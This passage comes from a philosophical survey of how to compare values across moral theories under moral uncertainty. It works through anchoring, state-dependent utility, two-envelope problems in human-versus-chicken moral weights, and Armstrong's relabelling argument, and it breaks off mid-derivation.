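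Even if Simone's theory includes no explanation, Tarsney suggests, she could reasonably hold that the interests of the badly off are worth between one and two times as much on the second theory as on the first. Call this ratio r. Suppose she has equal credence in the two theories and can give either 10 units of benefit to people below the threshold or a larger benefit to people above it. The equal-weight theory favours the larger benefit, and the other theory counts it at half weight.

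| Benefit to people above the threshold | Advantage on the equal-weight theory | Advantage of helping the badly off on the other theory | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 3 | 3.5r | Helping the badly off, at every r from 1 to 2 |
| 14 | 4 | 3r | Helping the badly off only if r is above 4/3 |
| 16 | 6 | 2r | The larger benefit, at every r from 1 to 2 |

A range of exchange rates therefore settles two of these three choices. This is a significant advantage of anchoring, because many real decisions are not close.

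It doesn't help us compare total and average utilitarianism, though. Both theories hold that welfare is good, but in a population of n, one more unit of welfare for one person adds 1 to the total and only 1/n to the average. We can scale the theories so that this unit has the same value on both at one population size, but not at every size. An advocate of the average view would have to explain why averages matter in a way that singles out a particular population, and it is hard to see what that explanation would be.

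When theories share a rule for handling uncertainty, a person may not need an exchange rate between them. Tarsney's example is David, who believes that an absolute prohibition applies to an act whenever the act is more than 50% likely to violate it. David could kill Thomas to stop him from killing ten people, but Thomas may be an innocent threat, someone who doesn't know the danger he poses. David thinks it 80% likely that Thomas is innocent and, independently, 60% likely that the prohibition on killing the innocent covers innocent threats. The chance that killing Thomas would violate the prohibition is then 48%, so David is permitted to kill him. Tarsney calls groups of theories that have enough in common for this kind of reasoning *comparability classes*.

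*Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison* (Aboodi 2022) explains why the easy cases succeed by looking at where the theories came from. In one example, Inti wants to eat a fish. She has the intuition that animal suffering is negligible compared with human concerns, but suspects that this is prejudice. She first assumes that the intuition is right and gives eating the fish a value of 1, avoiding it a value of −1, and a morally neutral act a value of 0. She then assumes that the intuition is wrong and, using the same unit, gives eating the fish a value of −6. Avoiding it stays at −1, because her disappointment at missing the meal matters equally either way. If she gives the two assumptions equal credence, avoiding the fish has an expected value of −1 and eating it has an expected value of −2.5. She needs no further argument for the exchange rate between the two sets of values,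 because she built both from the same unit.

Someone who copied one value function from Peter Singer and another from a rival philosopher would have no such unit, even if the numbers looked the same. Aboodi suggests that Tarsney's method should likewise rest on the person's own evidence that a good matters equally on both theories, which would deal with cases where a shared good has a different value on each. This account of when anchoring is justified is plausible, but it narrows the method considerably, because most people learn about total and average utilitarianism from other people's arguments rather than constructing both from a single unit of value of their own.

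### A natural anchor with an unwelcome result

A well-supported anchor can still give almost all the influence to a theory that the person considers extremely unlikely. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord imagine someone who is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and has the remaining 0.0001% of her credence in a near-absolutist theory, which permits lying only for a benefit as great as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. The natural anchor is the value of saving a life, since the near-absolutist theory seems to include everything that utilitarianism implies about lives and to add a very strong reason against lying.

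With this anchor, a lie is as bad as the loss of 10¹⁰⁰ lives on the near-absolutist theory. A credence of one in a million reduces this to 10⁹⁴ lives, so Nora would have to save more than 10⁹⁴ people before lying became the better choice. To justify a lie that saves four, she would have to reject the anchor and hold that a life is worth less than 4 × 10⁻⁹⁴ as much on the near-absolutist theory as on the utilitarian one, though nothing in the near-absolutist theory suggests that lives matter so little.

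Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord consider the result perverse and use it to motivate methods that give theories equal influence by adjusting the spread of their values. Ted Lockhart's rule of equal maxima and minima is an early example. They also set out the opposing case, that theories, unlike people, cannot be treated unfairly, so if the stakes really are higher on one theory, we should represent them that way. They disagree among themselves about whether equal influence has any bearing on how theories actually compare. A person could accept that the anchor gives the true exchange rate and still refuse to use it when deciding.

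The anchor may not be the cause of this problem. A utilitarian with no moral doubts would face it too if someone offered her a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives in exchange for a billion lives now. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, calls this effect *swamping* and observes that it comes from the same sensitivity to stakes that makes expected choiceworthiness attractive. Unless we add some limit, a rule that lets a small chance of a serious wrong outweigh a minor benefit will also let a tiny chance of an enormous wrong outweigh nearly everything.

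### Reasoning back from choices

Jacob Ross's other proposal is to work backwards from a judgement about a choice, as Raphael could to reach a rate of 0.5. In Ross's example, which Hedden quotes, a diner divides her credence between Singer's theory and a traditional moral theory, and can order a veal cutlet or a veggie wrap. To hold that a hundred times as much is at stake on Singer's theory is, among other things, to hold that she should order the wrap if and only if her credence in that theory is above about 0.01. (The exact figure is 1/101.)

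For total and average welfare, a single judgement is enough to fill in the whole table. Suppose a person with equal credence in the two views thinks a fall in welfare from 8 to 4 would be exactly worth it for a population of 50 billion. Her N must then be 30 billion, and for a population of 40 billion she should favour the policy only if her credence in the total view is above 0.6. If she also feels sure that the 40-billion policy is worthwhile at equal credence, her judgements conflict and she must revise one.

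Hedden objects that this is circular if the aim was to discover what to do from credences and theories alone. He accepts that it could serve the more modest purpose of keeping verdicts about different choices consistent, which is how many decision theorists see ordinary expected utility theory. But ordinary decision theory starts from preferences that people already have. Hedden says he has few intuitions about what morally uncertain people should do, apart from extreme cases where someone is nearly certain of one theory. He suspects that most readers do too, and the example supports him, since few people could say whether the right population is 50 billion or 35 billion.

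### Whether there is a rate to find

Edward Gracely, and later Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, argued from these difficulties that comparisons between theories are never possible. John Broome thinks that they almost never are. He argues, in a passage that Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord quote, that each theory values a change in population in its own units, so expected value theory is "rarely able to help with uncertainty about value".

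The argument doesn't depend on the lack of a universal unit of value. Gustafsson points out that national currencies have exchange rates without an overarching international currency. But theories have nothing like a market to make one rate less arbitrary than another. Hedden adds that we have some basis for comparing people. If two people undergo the same painful procedure, protest equally loudly and show similar brain activity, we have some reason to think they suffer equally. He doubts that theories have anything comparable to a shared biology.

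Makins separates two problems that tend to be conflated in these arguments. The Reference Problem is that theories may concern different kinds of value, and so have no common quantity to measure. The Scale Problem is that each theory has an arbitrary scale, even when the theories concern the same kind of value. Total and average utilitarianism have at least the Scale Problem, because agreement that welfare is what matters still leaves N open. A utilitarian and an absolutist about killing may have both problems.

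Tarsney concedes that he has no general solution for pairs like the utilitarian and the absolutist. If a person gave equal credence to both and was told to kill one person only to save seven or more, he can't see what would make seven the right threshold instead of six or twelve. But he denies that such cases give a reason to ignore moral uncertainty altogether. Some values may be incomparable even within a single theory, such as duties to one's country and duties to one's family. Some purely empirical gambles have no well-defined expected value, yet nobody infers that investors should stop calculating expected returns. If Clara can compare her theories, a sceptic needs some other reason to treat moral and empirical uncertainty differently.

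He also thinks some rough comparisons hold between very different theories. Suppose killing one innocent person would save another and prevent $1,000 of damage to a third person's car. The wrongness of the killing on a Kantian theory seems greater than the value of protecting the car on a utilitarian one. If that is right, Gracely's position is too strong, although a lower bound like this would settle very few choices.

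This reply answers the claim that comparison is never possible, but it does little to answer Broome's weaker claim. It also leaves open what to do when theories belong to different comparability classes. Tarsney tentatively suggests that a person could add up values within each class and then follow the class she finds most plausible. Gustafsson answers that this rule has the same flaw as My Favourite Theory. If the two theories in Raphael's case belong to different classes, the rule leads him to the same plan as My Favourite Theory does, and that plan is worse on both theories than playing safe.

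Gustafsson's own position is no less awkward, because his argument also counts against several other rules that don't compare theories, including a voting rule, and he still considers exchange rates between theories arbitrary. A sceptic who accepts both points has rejected the main alternatives to comparing theories without accepting that theories can be compared.

Philosophers who think there is a correct rate disagree about what makes it correct. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* explains that MacAskill has compared choiceworthiness to electric charge. An object's charge is the same whether we measure it in coulombs or faradays. Similarly, an option could have a real amount of choiceworthiness if a given theory is true, and we could compare that amount with the amount it would have on another theory. This would give the sceptic a fact of the matter, but the analogy provides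 no way to find out whether N is 10 billion or 40 billion.

Riedener's constructivism assumes the opposite, that comparisons between theories depend on facts about people who are morally uncertain. The comparisons result from an ideal deliberation, following epistemic norms, about what such a person ought to do. A constructivist can therefore agree with Gustafsson that the theories themselves contain no exchange rate. Like Ross's account, constructivism links comparisons to choices, but it offers norms for reaching the judgements that Hedden couldn't find by intuition.

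Riedener discusses a norm of conservatism, which favours changing one's moral beliefs as little as possible. If Clara once thought that only pleasure was good and now suspects that beauty is good too, the smallest change is to leave the value of pleasure unchanged, which supports Tarsney's formula. Similarly, a lifelong total utilitarian who begins to take the average view seriously could keep her old belief about how much it matters to raise everyone's welfare in the present world, which would select the ten-billion anchor.

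Epistemologists dispute conservatism, however. If it works in this way, two people with identical credences could have different exchange rates because they used to believe different things. On MacAskill's view, at least one of them would be mistaken. Constructivists can accept the difference, since they don't claim the rate is independent of the person. But this makes the rate a poor guide for a group, such as a government or a foundation, whose members held different beliefs before they came to the same theories.

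Makins would also base the comparison on something about the person, but he would use her desires. He imagines a lottery winner choosing between a malaria charity and her family. On an impartial theory, to which she gives a credence of 0.4, the charity is worth 1,000 and the family 10. On a theory that emphasises special obligations, to which she gives 0.6, the charity is worth 40 and the family 60. The charity therefore has an expected value of 424, and the family 40. Makins thinks the winner should replace each theory's figures with how much she would want each option if she supposed that theory was true. These desires reflect both her moral commitments and her other interests. If she would prefer the charity by 10 on the first supposition and her family by 20 on the second, weighting these preferences by her credences gives 4 for the charity and 12 for her family, so her family wins.

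This avoids the Reference Problem, since all the figures now measure the strength of one person's desires. Richard Bradley argues that we can't compare desires across different suppositions, because a supposition is a standpoint from which we evaluate things and not part of what we evaluate. Makins replies that such comparisons are ordinary. A person can want to go to the beach much more if it is sunny than if it is raining, and people readily compare how likely two events are on different suppositions.

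The proposal changes the question, though, because Makins is concerned only with whether people's choices fit their own aims. He accepts that two lottery winners with the same moral beliefs could rationally make different choices because one of them cares less about morality. A winner who wanted to know how much morality itself requires of her would still need the original exchange rate.

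## Choosing which good has constant value across theories

Tarsney's formula works for Clara only if a hedon has the same value whichever of her theories is true. An outcome whose value stays the same in this way is a *constant outcome*. Theories of ordinary risk also rely on constant outcomes, but there the value must be the same in every state of the world rather than under every moral theory. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane, who criticised Savage's constant acts, showed in 1990 that we can't tell from people's choices which outcomes are constant for them. The probabilities we attribute to a person therefore depend on which outcomes we assume to be constant.

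### Dollars and yen

Suppose Keiko doesn't know whether tomorrow's exchange rate will be 100, 125 or 150 yen to the dollar. We offer her three bets, one for each rate. Each bet pays one dollar at its rate and nothing at the other two, and she doesn't mind which bet she gets. If a dollar is worth the same to her at every rate, she must give each rate a probability of 1/3.

In yen, however, the three bets pay 100, 125 and 150. If a yen is worth the same to her at every rate, she must think a rate of 100 is the most likely, because she accepts the smallest prize for it. Her probabilities are then proportional to 1/100, 1/125 and 1/150.

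| Yen to the dollar | Probability, dollars constant | Value of a dollar, dollars constant | Probability, yen constant | Value of a dollar, yen constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1/3 | 1 | .4054 | 0.822 |
| 125 | 1/3 | 1 | .3243 | 1.028 |
| 150 | 1/3 | 1 | .2703 | 1.233 |

On either assumption, the probability multiplied by the value of a dollar is 1/3 in every row, so Keiko makes the same choices. She satisfies Savage's axioms either way. We might favour the yen if she lives in Osaka and buys everything in yen, but that would rely on facts about her life that her bets don't reveal. *The Effect of Exchange Rates on Statistical Decisions* (2011), by the same authors, returns to the problem because statisticians usually treat losses as numbers without units, although the unit can affect which decision ranks highest.

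When the value of an outcome varies with the state of the world, as the value of Jane's bathing suit did, utility is *state-dependent*. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives a short derivation of the general result. Suppose a person's choices maximise the sum of p(s) · u(x) over all states s, where p(s) is the probability of the state and x is what the person gets in it. Let q be any other set of probabilities that gives every state some chance. Then

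p(s) · u(x) = q(s) · [p(s) / q(s)] · u(x)

If we replace p with q and multiply the utilities in each state by p(s)/q(s), every option keeps the same expected utility. Choices therefore determine only the product of probability and scale in each state. We could say that Keiko is 98% sure of a rate of 100 and gives the other two rates 1% each, provided we add that a dollar is worth 98 times as much to her at either of those two rates as at a rate of 100.

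Frank Ramsey hoped to avoid this by starting with an event that the person doesn't care about in itself. Suppose that, for every pair of prizes, the person is indifferent between getting the first if the event happens and the second if it doesn't, and getting them the other way round. Ramsey's method gives the event a probability of 1/2, but only by assuming that each prize is worth the same whether or not the event happens. As Baccelli points out, a probability of 1/3 fits the person's preferences equally well if every prize is worth twice as much when the event happens.

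### Credence and scale

The same trade-off appears when we replace states with theories. If theory i has credence pᵢ and scale factor kᵢ, the expected choiceworthiness of an option A is the sum of pᵢ · kᵢ · uᵢ(A) over all the theories. We can infer the relative sizes of the products pᵢ · kᵢ from a person's choices, but not pᵢ and kᵢ separately.

We could infer an exchange rate of 0.5 from Raphael's judgement that the two options were equally good only because we had already set his credence in the speciesist theory at 0.6. A credence of 0.75 with an exchange rate of 1 would lead to the same judgement, and so would a credence of 0.9 with an exchange rate of 3. In each case, (1 − p) · k / p is 1/3, so a unit on the non-speciesist scale has a third of the influence of a unit on the speciesist scale. If Raphael says he is fairly sure of speciesism but that a great deal would be at stake if it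 were false, we can't tell him apart by his behaviour from someone who is less sure and thinks less is at stake.

New evidence doesn't separate credence from scale either. Suppose Raphael learns something that was three times as likely if the non-speciesist theory is true. His odds on that theory triple, so its relative influence rises from 1/3 to 1, whether he began with a credence of 0.6 and an exchange rate of 0.5 or a credence of 0.75 and an exchange rate of 1. If he knew how much influence each theory should have, he could make every choice and respond to all new evidence without knowing either number. Riedener therefore describes an alternative to expected choiceworthiness, Weighted Value Maximisation, that doesn't use credences.

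Most people, however, have a rough credence in each theory but no idea how much influence each should have, so they have to decide what to hold constant. They could choose a good that both theories recognise, such as pleasure in Clara's case, or merely a label, as in Stuart Armstrong's argument about relabelled outcomes.

### Extra judgements that separate the two

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane recovered unique probabilities by adding a hypothetical kind of bet, in which a random device determines the state of the world as well as the prize. Suppose a device will set the exchange rate at 100 yen to the dollar with a chance of 0.6 and at 150 with a chance of 0.4. Keiko must choose between getting a dollar if the rate is 100 and getting a dollar if it is 150. If she is indifferent, a dollar must be worth 1.5 times as much to her at the higher rate, as we would expect if yen are constant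 for her. If she is indifferent only when the chances are even, dollars are constant. Once we know how the value of a dollar varies, her original bets determine her probabilities.

This method relies on what Keiko says she would choose in situations she is unlikely to face. Many economists want to infer beliefs from actual choices alone, and Baccelli examines how far they can get. The usual view was that they could succeed only if the person had some influence over which state occurred, which economists call moral hazard. With such influence, the person's probabilities differ between acts, so the adjustment p(s)/q(s) that preserves the value of one act generally fails to preserve the value of another.

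Baccelli shows that influence isn't necessary, because some rules other than expected utility also use different probabilities for different acts. Under *maxmin expected utility*, for example, a person considers several sets of probabilities and judges each option by the set that gives it the lowest expected value. Suppose Mira considers credences of 0.4 and 0.6 in the first of two theories. She will use 0.4 for options that have more value on the first theory than on the second, and 0.6 for options that have more value on the second.

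We cannot redescribe Mira as we redescribed Keiko, by doubling every value on the second theory and halving its credence. Her two pairs of credences, (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), would become (0.4, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2), which add up to 0.7 and 0.8. To turn them back into credences, we would have to divide them by different numbers, and this would change how she ranks some options. Mira switches from one pair of credences to the other at exactly those options that she takes to be equally good on both theories, so we can tell from her choices how she compares the theories.

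The result holds if the sets of probabilities are varied enough, but only assuming that an outcome's value in a given state doesn't also depend on which act produced it. Baccelli also concedes that the numbers a cautious person uses may reflect caution as well as belief, and that the problem remains unsolved for ordinary expected utility. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to infer exchange rates between moral theories from choices. Nobody can influence which theory is true, so we can't use influence to separate credence from scale. Mira's caution lets us separate them only because she doesn't maximise expected choiceworthiness.

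Riedener keeps expected choiceworthiness and, like Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, adds hypothetical judgements. He uses each theory's own ranking of prospects and two kinds of overall ranking. The first covers imaginary cases where the theories have stated chances of being true, as if God had chosen the true theory with a random device. The second ranks prospects given the person's actual credences. If the rankings meet his conditions for comparing theories and also fit together in the right way, they determine a single set of credences and a single set of comparisons between theories.

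His example is a person, whom we can call Vera, who wonders whether to become a vegan. She is sure that only welfare matters. On one theory, animal welfare counts as much as human welfare, and on the other it counts half as much. Riedener takes her through three steps:

1. She works out what each theory implies about the relative value of human and animal welfare.
2. She imagines that each theory had an even chance of being true. She judges that it would be equally bad to cause a person's death only if the first theory is true and to cause one only if the second is true. A human life is therefore constant for her.
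3. She returns to her actual beliefs. She judges that causing two deaths if the first theory is true would be as bad as causing one if the second is true. Her credence in the first theory must be half her credence in the second, so her credences are 1/3 and 2/3.

Becoming a vegan would increase animal welfare by one unit and reduce human welfare by 0.6 units. The change is worth 0.4 on the first theory and −0.1 on the second, for an expected value of about 0.07. Vera should therefore become a vegan, although she thinks it is probably the worse option.

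Suppose instead that she holds animal welfare constant and keeps the same credences. Human welfare then counts double on the second theory, so becoming a vegan is worth −0.2 on that theory and her two options have equal expected value. But if she holds animal welfare constant and keeps her third-step judgement rather than her credences, her credences become 1/2 each and she should still become a vegan. That judgement already fixed how much influence each theory has, so a different constant changes only what we say her credences are.

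Riedener's theorem explains what it means for Vera to have one credence and exchange rate rather than another. It is less useful for finding the exchange rate, because in the second step she has to judge whether a death is equally bad on both theories. Riedener suggests that she might judge it equally bad because that is the simplest assumption, or the smallest change to what she believed before. If she has no view, her ranking is incomplete and violates one of the axioms. He accepts that an incomplete ranking may be reasonable when theories are not fully comparable.

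### Two envelopes

Vera's two answers at the same credences resemble the two-envelope puzzle. One envelope contains twice as much money as the other, and a person holds envelope A without having looked inside. If A contains x, B contains either 2x or x/2, each with probability 1/2. On average, B seems to contain 1.25x, so the person should switch. But the same argument, starting from B, implies that the person should switch back.

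In *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, Ackermans (2025) traces one version of the mistake to a unit that changes size. If the envelopes contain $50 and $100, then x, the amount in envelope A, is $50 when B is the larger and $100 when B is the smaller. The ratio B/A does average 1.25, but it is a bad guide to which envelope to choose, since each contains $75 on average.

Some changes of unit are harmless. If we measure each envelope as a share of the total, A and B each contain either 1/3 or 2/3, so both average 1/2, which is the right answer. Ackermans proves that a unit is safe if we can divide the possibilities into cases where both ratios are fixed and the unit has the same expected size in every case. The total meets this condition, because it is $150 whichever envelope is larger, but the amount in A does not. However, to check the condition we need to know the size of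 each unit in dollars, and we have no equivalent common measure when we compare moral theories.

### Humans and chickens

Holden Karnofsky described a moral version of the problem in a 2018 post for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that had to divide its money between helping people and helping farm animals. On an animal-inclusive view, a chicken counts at least 1% as much as a human, while on a human-centric view it counts for nothing. Karnofsky compared two methods for someone unsure which view is right.

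Method A measures everything in improved human lives. If we have 50% credence that a chicken counts for 1% of a human and 50% that it counts for nothing, its expected weight is 0.5% of a human. Helping 1,000 humans is then as good as helping 200,000 chickens, so it is better than helping 100,000 chickens but worse than helping 300,000. Method B measures everything in improved chicken lives. A human is then worth at most 100 chickens on the animal-inclusive view and an astronomical number on the human-centric view, so even 10% credence in the human-centric view would have nearly the same effect as certainty.

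We can keep the numbers finite by supposing that a chicken counts for 1% of a human on one view and 0.001% on the other, with equal credence in each. Let C be the value of helping a chicken and H the value of helping a human. With human value constant, we average C/H:

E[C/H] = ½ · 0.01 + ½ · 0.00001 = 0.005005

One human is therefore worth about 200 chickens. With chicken value constant, we average H/C:

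E[H/C] = ½ · 100 + ½ · 100,000 = 50,050

One human is now worth 50,050 chickens, about 250 times as many. The two methods disagree because the average of some numbers' reciprocals is not the reciprocal of their average. If C/H is equally likely to be a or b, the product of the two expected values is

E[C/H] · E[H/C] = (a + b)² / 4ab = 1 + (a − b)² / 4ab

This is 1 only if a equals b, so the methods agree only when there is no uncertainty about the ratio. In general, E[C/H] is at least as large as 1/E[H/C]. That is why animals get more weight when human value is held constant, and humans get more weight when chicken value is held constant.

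Switching the unit has the same effect as changing a credence. To convert values from human units to chicken units, we multiply them by 100 on the first view and by 100,000 on the second, which multiplies the second view's influence relative to the first by 1,000. If we had kept human value constant, we would have reached the same rate of 50,050 chickens per human by cutting the credence in the first view from 50% to 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. A person who switches the unit from humans to chickens will therefore act as if she had almost ruled out the first view, though she may not feel that she has changed her mind.

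The difference grows as the second view gives chickens less weight.

| A chicken's weight on the second view | Chickens per human, human value constant | Chickens per human, chicken value constant | Credence in the first view that would have the same effect as the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 182 | 550 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 200 | 50,050 | 0.1% |
| 0.00001% | 200 | 5,000,050 | 0.001% |
| 0 | 200 | No finite number | 0 |

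Holding human value constant keeps the answer at or below 200, however little a chicken counts on the second view. If chicken value is held constant instead, the answer rises without limit as the chicken's weight relative to a human shrinks. Holding human value constant is therefore more stable here, but only because the uncertainty is about how small a chicken's weight might be. It would be the unstable method if a chicken had a million times the weight of a human on one view.

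Some choices do not depend on the unit. In another of Karnofsky's examples, campaigns against cages improve 1,000 years of chicken life per dollar, established charities improve one year of human life per $500, and an exceptional opportunity, perhaps a treatment for a rare disease, would improve two million years of human life for $1 million. *Multiplier arguments are often flawed*, a later post on the same dispute, advises people to write out a table under each theory they find credible, without concentrating on those that favour animals most. The table below does this for one dollar of spending.

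| Use of one dollar | 1% view, in human years | 0.001% view, in human years | Average, human value constant | Average in chicken years, chicken value constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cage campaigns | 10 | 0.01 | 5.005 | 1,000 |
| Established charities | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 100 |
| Exceptional opportunity | 2 | 2 | 2 | 100,100 |

The cage campaigns do better than the established charities on both views, so they rank above them whether human or chicken value is held constant. They do better than the exceptional opportunity on the 1% view but worse on the 0.001% view. The campaigns rank above that opportunity if human value is held constant and below it if chicken value is.

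Karnofsky finds Method A more intuitive because it implies that more is at stake in the world if animals count. But he knows of no principle for choosing between the methods, and he suggests that the two views may have no common unit. He also thinks Method A is unfair to people who favour the human-centric view because they distrust explicit guesses about moral weights, since applying it requires an explicit guess about the probability that they are right.

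His tentative solution was to divide the money between views and judge the grants from each share by the corresponding view. He would also give up a modest amount of ordinary good on one view for an unusually large amount on another, which would favour the exceptional opportunity in the table. This may be a sensible way to run a foundation, but it still requires judgement about the size of each share and what counts as an unusually large amount of good.

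### Two elephants and a human

Brian Tomasik denies that the moral two-envelopes problem can be solved in the way the original envelope problem can. In Reducing Suffering's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, he imagines that we can spare either one human or two elephants from a temporary pain. We give equal credence to the view that all individuals count equally and the view that they count in proportion to their number of neurons. He supposes that an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human, based on an old estimate that he knows is wrong.

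Helping the two elephants is twice as good as helping the human on the first view and half as good on the second. If each view has probability ½ and we use the value of helping the human as the unit, helping the elephants has an expected value of ½ · 2 + ½ · ½ = 1.25, compared with 1 for helping the human. If we instead use the value of helping the elephants as the unit, the ranking reverses, with helping the human at 1.25 and helping the elephants at 1.

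Tomasik contrasts this with a case of purely factual uncertainty. Suppose we are sure that pleasure is what matters, and we measure it by how fast neurons fire in certain parts of the brain. We have studied humans and know that one human has 1 unit of pleasure. We think two elephants together have either ½ or 2 units, with equal probability. Their expected pleasure is 1.25 units, so we should favour the elephants. The argument doesn't work in reverse, because the elephants' pleasure varies between the two possibilities and the human's does not. If we had studied elephants first and were uncertain about humans, the same method would favour the human. What we know determines which quantity is constant, so we don't have to choose one.

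He argues that there is no such fact to rely on with two moral views. We can multiply all of the neuron view's values by 1,000 without changing any of its verdicts. Helping the human then has a higher expected value than helping the elephants (500.5 versus 251). He thinks the case easily misleads us because both views are utilitarian and differ only in a number. He would treat the conflict like one between utilitarianism and a ban on stealing, where few people would expect to find a natural exchange rate.

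His other examples don't involve brains. In one, Jim has a happy childhood, develops cancer at 23 and dies after months of severe pain. A traditional utilitarian thinks Jim's happiness outweighed his suffering ten to one, while a negative utilitarian, who gives more weight to suffering, thinks the reverse.

| | Traditional view | Negative view | Average at equal credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of happiness constant | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 100 = −90 | −40.5 |
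| Value of suffering constant | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 | 4.05 |

Jim's life is bad on balance if happiness has the same value on both views, and good on balance if suffering does. Happiness and suffering both matter on each view, so looking for a shared good, as Tarsney recommends, gives us two candidates and no way to choose between them.

Tomasik recommends that instead of averaging moral weights, we imagine a parliament in which a faction for each view bargains over how to use our resources. His argument depends on the claim that multiplying a theory's values by 1,000 never changes what the theory means. This is true when we consider a theory by itself, but MacAskill and his co-authors would deny it when we compare theories, since they think two theories can rank every option alike while more is at stake according to one of them. So the fact that we can rescale a theory shows that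 the rankings alone contain no common unit, but one could still come from elsewhere.

### Holding human experience constant

In *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, Michael St. Jules argues that the unit comes from our own experience. We care about pain because of how it feels, and we don't need a theory of consciousness to know how bad it feels. If we learned that humans have 86 billion neurons rather than 100 billion, our headaches would matter as much as before. He compares pain to water, which didn't become more or less important to human life when people learned that it was H₂O. Someone who valued water and then discovered that ice was water would conclude that the world contained more value, not that each litre was worth less.

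On this account, theories of consciousness are attempts to explain something we already know and value. The uncertainty is about how much of it other animals have, so it is factual. Human value stays constant, as in Tomasik's case of the known human and the unknown elephants, and Karnofsky's Method A is correct. Holding chicken value constant makes little sense to St. Jules, because we understand a chicken's suffering only by comparing it with our own. Chickens might also feel nothing, and holding their value constant would then mean dividing by zero.

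One objection is that other beings could make the same argument for holding the value of their own experience constant, so two well-informed agents of different species could disagree permanently about what to do. St. Jules replies that this would be no worse than other moral disagreements. Another objection is that our brains might contain conscious parts whose experiences we can't access, in which case introspection would miss some of what matters in a human. St. Jules would count these parts as additional beings whose interests matter.

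The argument seems strong when the number of neurons is evidence of how much an animal feels. It is weaker against someone who thinks that equally intense pain matters more in a larger brain, because that person can know exactly how a headache feels and still be unsure how much its importance depends on the brain it occurs in. St. Jules finds similar arguments less convincing for other disputes, including the one between moral realism and anti-realism, because value may have a different basis on each side.

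Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, relied on a similar distinction in its Moral Weight Project, which estimated the welfare capacities of farmed species. The project combined different ways of inferring an animal's capacity for pleasure and pain from its brain and behaviour, and gave humans a value of 1 on each. Its defenders reply to Tomasik that it never averages across moral theories. It assumes hedonism, on which only pleasure and pain matter, and the only uncertainty is about how much of each an animal can feel. A value of 0 always means no welfare, so 0 and 1 together fix the scale.

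This reply answers Tomasik if there is a fact about how much a chicken can feel, beyond the brain structure and behaviour used as evidence. If there isn't, choosing between neuron counts and behaviour is partly a decision about what to value, and the problem remains. The reply also limits how the estimates can be used. Many philosophers reject hedonism, and someone who is unsure about it needs a further exchange rate before using the project's numbers to choose between helping chickens and helping humans.

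### More than one human constant

St. Jules also raises a difficulty for his own proposal. Humans have several kinds of experience and interest, and we may be unsure how they compare. Suppose an unpleasant experience matters either twice as much or half as much as the frustration of a considered preference, with equal probability. If we hold the value of the experience constant, the frustration matters 1.25 times as much as the experience on average. If we hold the value of the preference constant, the experience matters 1.25 times as much as the preference's frustration on average. This is Tomasik's problem within one species. It can arise even within one kind of experience, since St. Jules says he is unsure how bad some of his own past pains were compared with others.

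His solution is to repeat the calculation with each human reference point held constant in turn. Where we know how two reference points compare, we can add up the results. Where we don't, he suggests using a method that needs no common scale, such as Tomasik's parliament. The results may still agree well enough to guide action. Suppose that, for every level of value x, a chicken has at least half the probability of reaching x/100 that a human has of reaching x. Then, whichever reference point we use,

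E[C] ≥ ½ · (1/100) · E[H] = 0.005 · E[H]

This follows because the expected value of a non-negative quantity is the area under the curve of its probability of reaching each level. The condition makes the chicken's curve at least half as high as the human's once we divide the human's levels by 100. One human is then worth at most 200 chickens, as in Karnofsky's original example, even if we never decide whether pain or preference is the better constant. St. Jules thinks something like the condition is plausible because the central moral reasons in the major theories have a fair chance of applying to chickens too.

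Anyone who held chicken value constant in the earlier example would have to reject the condition. On that scale, a human has a 50% chance of being worth 100,000, so the condition would require a chicken to have at least a 25% chance of being worth 1,000. But a chicken is always worth exactly 1. Someone might accept that scale because she suspects that human lives have enormous value that depends on something chickens lack, such as the ability to make and keep promises. Her uncertainty is about how much humans matter, so holding human value constant would assume that she is wrong.

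## The relabelling argument and what it assumes

We can use a human life or an hour of pleasure as a constant because we know what it is and can ask whether it matters equally on two theories. Stuart Armstrong's *A permutation argument for comparing utility functions* (2017) offers an argument in which only labels stay constant. It applies when two theories give the same list of values to the same options but in a different order. Armstrong concludes that we should then set the exchange rate at 1 and maximise expected choiceworthiness. The argument uses only the two lists of numbers, so it seems to yield an exchange rate without any judgement about which goods the theories share.

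### From mirror images to relabellings

Armstrong begins with a symmetric case. Suppose the utility function u gives option b a value of 3 and option c a value of 2, while v gives b a value of 2 and c a value of 3. Swapping the names of the options turns u into v and v into u. Armstrong argues that if we have equal credence in u and v, nothing distinguishes them, so we should maximise u + v.

We can restate this result in terms of the exchange rate, k. Suppose a rule implied that one unit on v's scale was worth two on u's, so that k was 2. Swapping the names of the options and the theories leaves every number in the problem where it was, so a rule that doesn't depend on names must still give 2. But the theories have changed places, so one unit on u's scale would now be worth two on v's. The only positive rate that avoids this contradiction is 1.

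Armstrong calls this kind of symmetry fragile. If the credences are 0.49 and 0.51, swapping the theories changes the problem, and the symmetry argument no longer applies. Most pairs of theories aren't mirror images either. His main argument is meant to cover unequal credences and asymmetric pairs, such as the one in this table.

| Option | u | v | Prize if u is correct | Prize if v is correct | Expected value, credence 0.6 in u | Expected value, credence 0.4 in u |
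|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3.5 | −1 | A | E | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| b | 3 | 2 | B | C | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| c | 2 | 3 | C | B | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| d | 0.5 | 3.5 | D | A | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| e | −1 | 0.5 | E | D | −0.4 | −0.1 |

Both functions use the values 3.5, 3, 2, 0.5 and −1. We can therefore define a relabelling ρ that sends each option to the one whose value on v equals its own value on u:

u(s) = v(ρ(s))

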